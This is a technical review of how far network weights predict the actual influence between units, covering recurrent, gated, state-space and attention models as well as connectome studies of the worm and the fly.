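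Unit 7, the most connected unit, sends connections to eight of the nine units, including itself, so it looks like a hub on a map of the weights. But at 50 steps per cycle, it sent and received little influence. At 11 steps per cycle, practically every unit responded to every other. At 7.5 steps per cycle, unit 3 responded strongly to all senders, and most strongly to unit 7. At 2.7 steps per cycle, hardly any unit responded to another.

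These maps are good evidence that influence cannot be read directly off the weights, but weaker evidence that influence changes, because they all summarise the same set of average lagged influences. If every slope were fixed at 1, W alone would determine every response, and the network would still favour different pairs at different frequencies because its paths have different lengths. Cessac and Sepulchre attribute the mismatch between weights and responses mainly to nonlinear effects. Separating these effects from those of path length would require running the same matrix with constant slopes and comparing the curves.

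The susceptibility also depends on the strength of the signal, which it could not do in a network with constant slopes. For signals from unit 3 to unit 1, the susceptibility stayed the same for amplitudes between 0.0005 and 0.002 but became distorted at higher amplitudes. At 0.01, the resonances were sharper. A signal of this amplitude from unit 0, at about 20 steps per cycle, came through most clearly at unit 5 and could not be recovered well at units 2, 3 or 8. Even at unit 5, the trajectories with and without the signal looked the same.

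Both networks were small and random. Cessac and Sepulchre argue that the general behaviour is typical of this kind of model, but that the particular frequencies depend on which random weights were drawn. Training could make such frequency-specific routes more pronounced or remove them.

### How learning moves the slopes

Siri and colleagues come closer to comparing influence between states. They state outright that the weight matrix is not sufficient to relate a network's structure to its dynamics, and analyse the Jacobian instead. Their networks of 100 units begin with random weights and chaotic activity, then learn by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The weights stay constant for an epoch of 10,000 steps, after which the rule updates them:

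new W = λ × old W + (α/N) × Γ

Here N is the number of units, α sets the learning rate, and Γ contains the Hebbian changes. A connection receives a positive change if both its units were active on average during the epoch, a negative change if only the sender was active, and no change if the sender was inactive. λ makes old weights decay. When λ is 0.8, a weight that receives no Hebbian change loses a fifth of its size every epoch.

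The learning rule changes W between epochs, so the study does not isolate the slopes as neatly as one would like. It does, however, separate their contribution from that of the weights. Siri and colleagues proved an upper limit on the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow:

largest exponent ≤ log ‖W‖ + average of log (largest slope in the network)

‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. It is constant throughout an epoch, while the slope of the units' activation functions depends on the states the network visits. Small differences between states can therefore stop growing either because the weights shrink or because the units saturate.

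The exponent started at about 0.21 and soon fell below zero. In one example, the activity had become a repeating cycle by the fifth epoch and was completely still by the hundredth. When λ was below 1, fading weights accounted for much of the decline. But activity also became simpler when λ was 1 and old weights did not fade. Siri and colleagues attribute that result to growing saturation.

A summary of the weights would have given little warning. *A view of Neural Networks as dynamical systems* (Cessac, 2009) reports that the usual graph statistics showed no salient change in the weight matrix during this kind of learning. The only useful indicator was an increase in the number and strength of positive feedback loops, in which a change returns to its source with the same sign. Such loops tend to drive units to either end of their range, where the slopes are low.

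Siri and colleagues also measured how much the units' average slopes changed when they removed the input pattern at different stages of learning, without changing the weights W. The pattern, which the network was learning, gave each unit its own small constant input. No input was larger than 0.010, in a network whose activations range from 0 to 1. Removing the pattern changed the slopes little in the first epochs, much more a few epochs later, and hardly at all after long training. The slopes changed most when the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian was close to 1 in magnitude.

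An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a change in a particular direction. If that factor is μ, a constant input in that direction has an effect of 1 at first, then adds μ, μ² and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − μ). The total is 10 when μ is 0.90 and 100 when μ is 0.99. Raising the slopes by a tenth can therefore increase the long-run influence tenfold if the network is near the boundary where disturbances neither grow nor die out. When μ is 0.5, the same change would raise the total only from 2 to about 2.2. Siri and colleagues derived this sum for a network at rest and expected something similar in the chaotic case.

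Their result therefore suggests that a tiny input can reorganise influence in a network near the boundary but does little in one far from it. The size of the peak effect is harder to judge because they rescaled the changes in slope to run from 0 to 1. The network had also learned only one fixed pattern by a simple local rule, which is very different from training on a task.

### Learning with the weights frozen

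If slopes can change influence so much, it should be possible to train a network to do something new without changing its weights. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, froze every weight at a random value and trained only the biases of the hidden units. Changing a unit's bias moves the unit to a different part of its activation curve, where the slope is different.

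A low enough bias switches a ReLU unit off by keeping its pre-activation negative whatever input it receives. A recurrent network of 100 ReLU units has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations of on and off units. Each combination leaves a different part of W in operation, although a given network may reach only a few of them.

Williams and colleagues turned this idea into a proof. If a small network with suitable weights can do a task, a sufficiently large random network will almost certainly contain a group of units with nearly the same weights. Training the biases then only has to reproduce the small network's biases in that group and switch off all the other units. For networks with one hidden layer, training the biases alone is therefore enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs.

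The version for recurrent networks bears more directly on lagged influence. It shows that a wide enough random network can follow any continuous dynamical system that stays within a bounded region, as closely as desired and for a fixed number of steps, if one can choose the network's biases and starting state. The theorem covers one target system at a time, but the argument extends to any finite list of systems, because a larger random network will almost certainly contain a suitable group of units for each. One set of weights could then support a different pattern of influence for each system on the list.

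This proof shows that such networks exist, but not how large they need to be. Williams and colleagues say the widths it requires are orders of magnitude larger than their experiments needed. In one experiment, they trained a feedforward network with a single hidden layer of 32,000 units on seven image tasks. Each task was to sort small greyscale pictures into ten classes, such as handwritten digits, items of clothing or characters from several scripts. The network used the same random weights for all seven tasks, and only the biases differed.

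This network did about as well as a fully trained one of the same size on most of the tasks, and was significantly worse on only one, a set of Japanese characters. It had 32,000 trained parameters per task, compared with about 25 million in the fully trained network, but it had to be wide. When both kinds of network had the same number of trained parameters, those with trained biases did slightly worse than fully trained ones once the networks were large, but better when there were very few parameters.

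The network computes y = A φ(Bx + b), where x is the image, b holds the biases, and A and B are the frozen weights. The influence of each pixel on each output is an entry of A D B, where D again has the slopes on its diagonal. Two smooth functions with the same derivatives everywhere can differ only by a constant, and adding a constant could not turn a digit classifier into a clothing classifier. The pixels must therefore influence the outputs differently in the two tasks, and since A and B are the same in both, the difference comes entirely from D.

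The activity of the hidden units supports the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues measured how much each unit's activation varied across the test images of each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. Some groups were selective for particular tasks. A unit whose activation barely varies within a task does little to distinguish that task's images, so the network appears to use partly different sets of units for different tasks, even though its weights are the same. This evidence is indirect because variance measures activity, not the response to a perturbation.

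These experiments show what changes in slope can achieve while the weights are fixed, but not how much a network relies on them when training can also adjust the weights. Such a network might keep its units in a narrow range of slopes and store the differences between tasks in W. Its weights would then be a much better guide to influence than those of a random network.

A bias is also equivalent to a constant input, so the same effect can come from outside the network. Williams and colleagues note that neuroscientists often use biases to model steady signals from other brain areas, and that these signals may let an animal switch quickly between tasks without changing its synapses. They compare this to language models, where a fixed prefix of instructions or examples changes how the model processes the text that follows without changing any weights.

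## What do gates and attention add?

In the networks described so far, a single weight, W_ij, linked unit j to unit i. Most sequence models instead link the same two units through several weight matrices, which the network multiplies by factors it computes for each input. As a result, even the one-step influence of j on i can change sign, which slopes alone do not allow.

### One step of a gated recurrent unit

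Despite its name, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a whole layer of units, each with two gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another signal. One step works as follows:

z = σ(Wᶻ h + Uᶻ x + bᶻ)

r = σ(Wʳ h + Uʳ x + bʳ)

g = tanh(Wᵍ (r ⊙ h) + Uᵍ x + bᵍ)

h(t+1) = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ g

Here h is the state at time t, x is the next input, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The candidate state g holds a possible new activation for each unit. The update gate z sets how far each unit moves from its old activation towards its candidate. The reset gate r scales each unit's old activation before the network uses it to compute the candidates.

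*Deconstructing Recurrence, Attention, and Gating* (Heidenreich, Vlachas and Koumoutsakos, 2024) lists a separate weight matrix for each gate and another for the candidate state. A GRU has two gates, so one with 100 units has 30,000 recurrent weights, three for every ordered pair of units. Anyone comparing an estimate with "the weight" from unit j to unit i must first say which of the three they mean.

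Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, differentiates this step exactly. The one-step influence of unit j on unit i is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Size | How the change travels |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 1 − z_i, and only when i = j | The unit keeps part of its old activation |
| Candidate | z_i (1 − g_i²) Wᵍ_ij r_j | Unit j contributes to the candidate of i |
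| Update gate | (g_i − h_i) z_i (1 − z_i) Wᶻ_ij | Unit j changes how far i moves towards its candidate |
| Reset gate | z_i (1 − g_i²) Σ_k Wᵍ_ik h_k r_k (1 − r_k) Wʳ_kj | Unit j changes how much of each unit k enters the candidate of i |

The factors 1 − g_i², z_i (1 − z_i) and r_k (1 − r_k) are the slopes of tanh and σ.

The candidate term resembles the ungated formula, in which the receiving unit's slope multiplies a weight, but the receiver's update gate and the sender's reset gate also scale it. If both gates stayed at 1, it would be the only term. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) point out in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* that the reset gate scales the columns of the weight matrix. A closed reset gate can therefore remove one sender from the candidate and leave another at full strength, which slopes cannot do because they scale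 only the rows.

The update-gate term can reverse the sign of an influence. Suppose Wᵍ_ij is 0.5, Wᶻ_ij is 2, and unit j has no effect on any reset gate, while unit j's own reset gate is almost fully open. The input has set unit i's update gate to 0.5 and its candidate to 0. The rows below differ only in unit i's existing activation.

| Present activation of unit i | Candidate term | Update-gate term | Influence of j on i |
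|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Raising unit j opens unit i's update gate, which pulls i towards 0. That lowers i if it is above 0 and raises it if it is below. The weights, gates and slopes are the same in all three rows.

When a GRU is at rest, each unit equals its candidate value, so the update-gate term disappears. Can and colleagues note that the update gate does not affect where a GRU can come to rest, but strongly affects how the network responds to a push away from that point. Two GRUs could therefore rest at the same activations and recover from the same push at very different speeds.

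The reset-gate term involves a third unit. Suppose unit j has no weight to unit i in either Wᵍ or Wᶻ, but has a weight of 2 to the reset gate of unit k. Unit k has an activation of 0.8, a half-open reset gate and a candidate weight of 1.5 to unit i. If unit i again has an update gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0, the influence of j on i is

0.5 × 1 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.3

The activation of k does not change during this step, so j's influence on i is still direct, but its value depends on that activation. If k were at 0, j would have no influence on i, and if k were at −0.8, the influence would be −0.3.

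### How long a unit keeps its value

Retention is the only term without a weight. It also bypasses tanh, so a saturated candidate does not weaken it. Over several steps, the share of a change that unit i keeps by this route is the product of its retention factors, 1 − z_i, at those steps.

With an update gate of 0.01, a unit keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of a change over ten steps. With a gate of 0.5 it keeps 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The weights can be identical in the two cases, because an input that adds 4.6 to the gate's pre-activation is enough to move the gate from 0.01 to 0.5. The gate need not stay open for long, either. If it is 0.01 for nine steps and 0.9 for one, only 9% of the change is left. *Time-Scale Coupling* makes the same point in general terms: *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) finds that with several gates, attenuation differs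 between units and depends on the whole sequence of gate values. (Some papers define the update gate the other way round. Can and colleagues use z for the share a unit keeps, so the slow unit in this example would have a gate of 0.99 in their notation.)

These percentages cover retention alone. A unit also influences its own later activation through the candidate and the gates, and this influence can add to the retained part or cancel some of it.

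Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the older of the two designs, store two numbers per unit: a cell value c and an output h. Their update is

c(t+1) = f ⊙ c(t) + i ⊙ g, and h(t+1) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t+1))

The forget gate f, the input gate i, the output gate o and the candidate g each have their own weight matrix, so four weights link every ordered pair of units. Retention now depends on the forget gate, and in Livi's Jacobian the effect of a cell value on the next cell value is exactly f. The output gate can keep a change in the cell from reaching the unit's output h. Suppose the forget gate is 0.99 throughout, the cell value is near 0, and the output gate stays shut for nine steps before opening to 0.9. Adding 0.1 to the cell has no effect on any output for nine steps, then raises the unit's output by about 0.08 at the tenth.

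Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, analyzed how gates affect large networks with random weights. Their model runs in continuous time, with one matrix for the units and one for each of two gates. The update gate acts as an adjustable time constant. As it becomes more like an on-off switch, some of the Jacobian's eigenvalues gather at the value for which a disturbance neither grows nor fades, and their share equals the share of closed gates. The other gate scales a unit's output. Constant inputs usually calm a large ungated network, but in some networks with this gate, they can abruptly turn a stable state into strong chaos, so that influence that would have died away grows instead.

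That theory concerns untrained networks. Livi trained several designs and estimated a time scale for each unit. In a network with a single constant gate, nearly all the units had the same time scale. GRU units covered a broad range. Most LSTM units had time scales of about two steps, but a few were much slower. These estimates are only a rough guide to lagged influence. They were designed to explain learning, so they include the effect of the training algorithm and leave out influence between different units. Still, they suggest that when units have separate gates, training gives them different time scales.

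### State-space models with input-dependent decay

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose state follows a linear rule, with no activation function between one step and the next. In Mamba, the best-known selective version, the coefficients of that rule depend on the current token (a word or piece of a word). The signal runs through many parallel channels. Each channel has a small set of units, called modes, which follow

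h_m(t) = exp(−a_m Δ(t)) h_m(t−1) + Δ(t) B_m(t) u(t)

y(t) = Σ_m C_m(t) h_m(t)

Here u is the channel's input and y its output. Training fixes the decay rate a_m of each mode. Fixed weight matrices turn the current token into the step size Δ, the write coefficients B and the read coefficients C. The name "step size" comes from continuous-time models, but *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) suggests thinking of these values as gates that balance the past state against the current input.

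The modes do not feed into one another, so the Jacobian of the state from one step to the next is diagonal. All the interesting influence runs between positions in the text. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the recurrence to find it. For an earlier position s and a later position t, the influence of u(s) on y(t) is

Σ_m C_m(t) × exp(−a_m Δ(s+1)) ⋯ exp(−a_m Δ(t)) × Δ(s) B_m(s)

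Every factor depends on the input. The exponents add, so decay depends on the total of the step sizes between the two positions. With a decay rate of 1 and a step size of 0.1, a mode keeps exp(−2), or 13.5%, of a change after 20 steps. With the same weights but a step size of 1, it keeps exp(−20), about two billionths.

This formula holds the coefficients fixed, so it leaves out the influence a token has by changing them. Suppose a mode with a decay rate of 1 holds a value of 1 from earlier in the text, and the next token has a write coefficient of zero. The mode keeps 0.90 if that token produces a step size of 0.1, but only 0.37 if it produces a step size of 1. The token adds nothing to the mode in either case, but it still changes later outputs by erasing part of the earlier value.

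Designers can choose which parameters depend on the input. *TIDES* (2026) makes the decay rate depend on the input and uses the step size for elapsed time, so the model's state can decay faster at the boundary of an event. Training also affects how much the decay depends on the input. In *ZetaGPT* (2026), a language model that combines state-space layers with attention, the standard deviation of the decay across token positions grew from 0.037 to 0.094 during training.

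*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements on trained models. Because the modes are separate, a channel's output is an exact sum of their contributions. Bhattacharya ran prose, code and technical text through Mamba models of several sizes and removed half of the modes, keeping either those that had contributed most on other passages or those that contributed most on the current passage. In the layer where the choice mattered most, selecting modes for the current passage produced about half the output error of selecting them from other passages. This held in every model, including one with 7 billion parameters.

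Part of this advantage could come from choosing modes on the same passage used to measure the error. Bhattacharya therefore repeated the comparison after replacing one coefficient at a time with its average over all the text. The table gives the tailored selection's error divided by the fixed selection's error, so a value near 1 means the most important modes hardly depend on the passage. Each value is a median over a group of middle layers in the smallest model.

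| Coefficient held at its average | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Write coefficients B | 0.96 |
| Read coefficients C | 0.84 |
| Step size Δ | 0.72 |

With B held constant, the ratio is 0.96, so most of the advantage does reflect a change in how the model uses its modes, and the step size, usually treated as the source of Mamba's selectivity, has little to do with that change. This is consistent with the decay example because all the modes in a channel share one step size, which can lengthen or shorten their memory together without changing which of them matter most. Bhattacharya's test measures the relative importance of the modes, not how long a token's influence lasts.

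### Attention

Transformers, the design behind most large language models, have no state that passes from one position to the next. Each position has its own list of activations, x_s for position s, and attention combines information across positions. Fixed matrices turn each list into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of an earlier position s for a later position t is the dot product of q_t and k_s, divided by the square root of their length d. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention coefficients α_ts, which are positive and sum to 1. The output at t is the weighted average

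o_t = Σ_s α_ts v_s

and another fixed matrix, W_O, carries it back to the units at position t.

If the coefficients are held fixed, the influence of position s on position t is α_ts W_O W_V, where W_V is the matrix that produces the values. The product W_O W_V is the same for every text and pair of positions, while α_ts varies with both. A layer's influence is the sum over its attention heads, each of which has its own matrices and coefficients. For example, two heads might link unit j at one position to unit i at another with fixed weights of 1 and −1. If their coefficients are 0.6 and 0.1, the influence is 0.5. If the coefficients are swapped in another text, the influence is −0.5.

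Attention can connect distant positions in one operation, so an influence across 500 tokens may be direct. Later layers add indirect routes through the positions in between.

The coefficients do change, however, when someone perturbs an earlier position. The perturbation alters the key at s, which alters its score and therefore every coefficient at t. *AlphaToken* (2026) reduces this route to a short formula, which amounts to

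change in o_t = α_ts (v_s − o_t) × change in score

A higher score for position s pulls the output towards the value at s. Suppose position t divides its attention equally between two positions with values 2 and −1, so its output is 0.5. A unit at the first position that feeds only into the key, not the value, raises the score by 0.1. The fixed-coefficient formula gives that unit no influence, but the output rises by about 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.075. This route has little effect when α_ts is near 0, and also when it is near 1, because the output is then already close to v_s. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) and *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) also separate out a query route, which applies only when the perturbation is at position t itself.

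*AlphaToken* treats the route through the scores as minor because its formula includes a division by √d. That is a weak reason, since the division is there to offset the tendency of dot products to grow with d. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They divided the size of the heads' combined influence by the sum of their separate sizes, which shows how far the heads cancel. Of two language models, including the key route barely changed this ratio in Qwen2.5-0.5B (from 0.387 to 0.395) but raised it from 0.283 to 0.458 in OPT-1.3B. A negligible route could not have raised the ratio that much, although the ratio does not measure the size of the key route.

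Including the key route made no difference in an untrained Pythia-410M, a third language model. This fits the argument in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) that the route through the scores vanishes before training. Queries and keys are unrelated at that stage, so attention is roughly uniform. For example, the tenth position gives each of the first ten positions a coefficient of about 0.1, whatever the text.

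Chowdhury compared an untrained 24-layer model with a trained one of the same design. Each of the 200 test sequences consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, with no markers at the joins. In the untrained model, influence on the final position varied smoothly and was high at the start and end of the text. The trained model kept that overall shape but added sharp spikes at the joins. The architecture therefore accounts for some of the pattern of influence between positions, and training makes the rest depend on the text's content.

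### Influence across whole models

A large model has many layers of attention and other operations between its input and output, so the coefficients of one layer only partly determine how an input token affects the output. Maiorca and colleagues estimated the Jacobian of all of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 85 documents, added up each input token's influence on all later outputs, and compared these totals with the attention each token had received, averaged over heads. The rank correlation was 0.53 after they removed the effect of position. Multiplying each coefficient by the size of what the head writes from that token raised the correlation to 0.64. Attention is thus a useful but incomplete guide to influence, and taking the fixed matrices into account improves it.

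They also compared influence across 16 models with different weights, using an estimate that takes less compute. On the same document, the pattern of influential tokens in one model had an average correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the others, or 0.68 when they left out models from the same family. When the consensus came from a different document, the correlation was about 0.03. Knowing the text is therefore more useful for predicting which tokens will matter most than knowing which of these models is processing it. This result concerns totals over many units and outputs, so it does not extend to the influence of one particular unit on another.

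The agreement does not depend on attention. In four Mamba models, the pattern of influential tokens correlated with the transformers' average attention pattern at 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the influence pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

In both Mamba and the transformers, influence also fell with distance as a power law, with an exponent between about one half and two thirds. At an exponent of one half, a token 400 positions back still has a tenth of the influence of one 4 positions back. This seems to conflict with *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025), which proves that dependence in a state-space model decays exponentially with distance. The likely explanation is that a trained model contains many modes, each decaying exponentially but at very different rates. The fast ones dominate at short distances and the slow ones at long distances, so their sum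 can follow a power law over the range that Maiorca and colleagues measured.

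## When does the wiring predict the influence?

States, inputs and texts change how strongly a network's units affect one another, but only within limits that the weights set. In a simple recurrent network, these limits are strict and easy to compute. Unlike measurements of influence, they are also guaranteed to hold for untested inputs.

### Limits that hold in every state

In a tanh network without gates, the weight limits one-step influence for perturbations of any size. Because tanh never changes by more than its input does, adding δ to unit j moves unit i by at most |W_ij| × |δ| one step later, always in the direction that the weight's sign implies. Derivatives do not give such a limit. In the three-unit network with B saturated, one derivative-based prediction was about 16 times too small, but the actual change of 0.089 was still far below the 3.0 that the weights allow.

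A weight of zero rules out direct influence. Each unit in Cessac and Sepulchre's nine-unit network receives four connections, so 45 of the 81 possible pairings (counting each unit paired with itself) have zero weight. In those pairings, the sender cannot affect the receiver one step later, whatever the network's state.

At a longer lag τ, the influence of j on i cannot exceed the entry in row i and column j of |W|^τ, where |W| is the weight matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value. If that entry is zero, no path of τ connections leads from j to i, so j cannot affect i at that lag.

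If the entry is not zero, the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful as the lag grows, because it adds up all the paths as if every slope were 1 and no two paths cancelled. In a network of 100 tanh units with random weights of mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, a typical influence at rest is about 0.1 at both lag two and lag five. The limit is about 0.64 at lag two and 320 at lag five.

Networks with small weights are an exception, because their weights alone show that long-lag influence is negligible. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to no more than 0.8, a change shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, so no unit can retain more than about 1% of it after 20 steps. In the random network above, the absolute weights into each unit add up to about 8, so this argument does not apply.

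The weights closely predict one-step influence when the units stay near rest. If every activation stays between −0.3 and 0.3, every tanh slope is at least 0.91 and each one-step influence is within 9% of its weight. Anyone who can run the network can record the activations and check whether they stay in this range. The approximation gets worse with lag, since a ten-step path with slopes of 0.91 keeps only 39% of the product of its weights.

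Far from rest, the senders to any one unit can still be ranked correctly by their weights in W, but comparing influences on different units also requires the units' slopes. For example, a weight of 1 into a unit with an activation of 0.9 gives an influence of 0.19, while a weight of only 0.25 into a unit with an activation of 0.3 gives 0.23.

These limits depend on the activation function. They also hold for ReLU units, but the gain of 3.5 in Cessac and Sepulchre's eight-unit network raises the one-step limit to 3.5 times the weight. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many language models, has slopes between about −0.13 and 1.13, so an influence can slightly exceed the weight or have the opposite sign.

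### Guarantees and measurements

An influence measured on a dataset, by contrast, may not hold for other inputs. Suppose someone studies the three-unit network only on data in which B always receives an input of 3. They would find that A's influence on C is about 0.005 and might conclude that A hardly matters. On the first input that leaves B at rest, the influence would be 3.0. They could have seen from the weights that the influence might be this large, because the limit of 3.0 doesn't depend on the data.

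The weights, by contrast, do not show whether a connection matters on every input or would matter only on inputs the network never receives. If they set a low limit on a connection's influence, that influence must be small, but a high limit means only that it could be large.

### What gates leave of these limits

In a GRU, the limits do not hold for any of the three recurrent weight matrices alone. The table compares the two designs using the worked examples from the previous section.

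| Guarantee | Tanh network without gates | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| One-step influence is no larger than the weight | Always true | Fails: a candidate weight of 0.5 gave an influence of 0.70 |
| Influence has the weight's sign | Always true | Fails: the same weight gave −0.20 |
| A zero weight means no direct influence | Always true | Fails: with no candidate or update weight, the influence was 0.3 through a reset gate |
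| The weights approximate the Jacobian near rest | True | True only after correcting for the gates |

A weaker limit survives if one uses all three matrices. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, and activations that start between −1 and 1 stay there. For two different units, the four-term Jacobian then gives

|influence of j on i| ≤ |Wᵍ_ij| + ½ |Wᶻ_ij| + ¼ Σ_k |Wᵍ_ik| |Wʳ_kj|

Unit j cannot directly influence unit i if all three terms are zero. This is rare in a fully connected GRU, because the last term includes every unit k with a reset gate that j can change. With 100 units and random weights of the same size as before, the three terms average about 0.08, 0.04 and 0.16. More than half of the limit therefore comes from routes that involve a third unit, and the weights between j and i do not describe those routes.

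Near rest, the Jacobian becomes simple again. If all biases and inputs are zero, both gates are 0.5, and the influence of j on i is a quarter of Wᵍ_ij, plus 0.5 when i and j are the same unit. But training usually changes the biases, and therefore the gates, so calculating what fraction of each candidate weight contributes to the influence requires the gate values.

Attention has a similar partial limit. While the attention coefficients stay fixed, the influence through one head cannot exceed the corresponding entry of W_O W_V in magnitude, because no coefficient exceeds 1. Influence through the keys can exceed this limit because it changes the coefficients. In a language model that reads from left to right, the architecture guarantees that later positions cannot affect earlier ones.

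### An atlas of influence in the worm

The most direct biological tests of how well wiring predicts influence used the roundworm *C. elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used worms engineered so that a focused laser could activate any single neuron while the brightness of every neuron showed its activity. In 113 animals, they stimulated one neuron, mostly chosen at random, every 30 seconds for up to half a second. They recorded responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. These responses include signals that travelled by any route, so the atlas's "functional connections" are effective connections in this report's vocabulary, as Randi and colleagues point out.

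They compared each pair's responses with recordings made without stimulation and applied two statistical tests, one for a reliable response and one for a reliable absence of response. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed the first test. Many of the other 94% passed neither test, so they can't be counted as unconnected.

The wiring predicted some of the results. Pairs of neurons were most likely to respond when they were directly wired, and less likely the longer the shortest wired path between them. Among the pairs that responded, the shortest path averaged 2.1 connections, so many signals either crossed several synapses or travelled outside the wiring.

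But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs passed the test for *no* response. Part of this mismatch may come from the definitions. Randi and colleagues counted two neurons as wired if even one of four mapped animals had a single contact between them. They also counted a response as absent if it stayed within 1.2 standard deviations of the unstimulated recordings, so they could have counted some weak effects as absent.

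A synapse count describes only the direct link between two neurons, but a measured response reflects signals that arrive by any route. For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They based connection strengths on synapse counts and signs on gene expression, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero, meaning the best proportional fit to the predictions did worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

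They then fitted the strength and sign of every connection in the simulation to the measurements, without adding any connection missing from the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor. Wrong strengths and signs therefore explain some of the failure but probably not all of it.

Signals outside the wiring explain another part of the mismatch. Neurons can release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift to cells that the releasing neuron does not touch. In 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, responses agreed better with the anatomy than in normal worms, though still poorly. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate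 only through this kind of release.

The negative R² therefore should not count as evidence against the weights of a trained network. Its equations describe every signal in the network, and its file contains the exact strength and sign of every connection. By contrast, the worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical but excites it with another. If the comparison were repeated on an artificial network, a simulation using the real weights, activation function and starting state would be identical to the network, so R² would be 1.

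One result from the worm applies better to trained networks. For many pairs of neurons, the size, timing and even sign of the response varied between trials, partly because the stimulated neuron itself responded differently each time. Randi and colleagues still found variation after correcting for this, and they attribute it to the network's state and history, chemical modulation, changing synapses and differences between animals. Only the first cause, state and history, exists in a trained network, but the earlier sections show that it can be enough to reverse the sign of an influence.

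The atlas's measured responses also gave the best predictions of the correlations between undisturbed neurons. Raw synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, and the simulation did better than the counts because it included indirect routes.

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, are less pessimistic about the worm's wiring, and cite an earlier study that found that physical connections do capture causal relationships. Their own model of 15 neurons that control crawling takes its synapses from the wiring diagram, and the signs and strengths of those synapses from recordings of brain activity. The model switches between forward and backward crawling much as real worms do. But its task was easier than that of the simulation in the atlas, because it takes the activity of 112 other neurons directly from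 recordings, which already include the effects of any signals that reached those neurons outside the wiring. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, still describe the exact relationship between the worm's structure, dynamics and behaviour as unresolved.

### When the wiring is known but the neurons are not

Connectomes (full wiring maps) of the fruit fly's brain leave similar gaps. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) notes that the map specifies the paths by which neurons can affect each other but not how strongly they do. According to a recent review, *Connectomes*, simulations have to infer the sign of each connection from the chemical that the neuron probably releases, and its strength from the number of synapses.

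Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied what would still be missing if the strengths and signs of the connections were also known, as they are in a trained network. They used one recurrent network as a stand-in for the brain and gave a second network its weights, but not the properties of its individual units, such as biases and gains. They then adjusted these properties in the second network until it reproduced the activity of a few recorded units in the first. Two of the stand-in networks used real fly wiring, from a movement circuit in the larva and the head-direction system of the adult.

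The second network could then predict the activity of the *unrecorded* units well above chance. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. Without the weights, prediction failed. Knowing the exact wiring therefore lets a small amount of data predict much more, although the wiring alone is compatible with many different networks. That ambiguity fits the results of Williams and colleagues, who changed a network's task through its biases alone. A trained network's file also contains the biases, so this uncertainty affects only someone who looks at W alone.

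Knowing a circuit's purpose can substitute for some of the missing recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled 64 cell types in the fly's motion-vision pathways. They took the connections from measurements, trained the unknown properties on a visual task, and found that the model could predict the activity of real neurons.

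Wiring and task together still do not fully determine how cells in a trained model respond. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) points out that one cell type prefers different directions of motion in two groups of these trained models. The groups' average errors on the task are almost identical, at 5.297 and 5.316.

Liu then tested how much claims about fly wiring depend on properties missing from the map. One test used a model of the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that learns to associate odours with reward or punishment. Liu compared the real wiring with shuffled versions across 200 combinations of seven unmeasured properties. Keeping the reward and punishment pathways separate, as the fly does, helped in 88% of the combinations in which the real-wiring model could do the task, and hurt in none.

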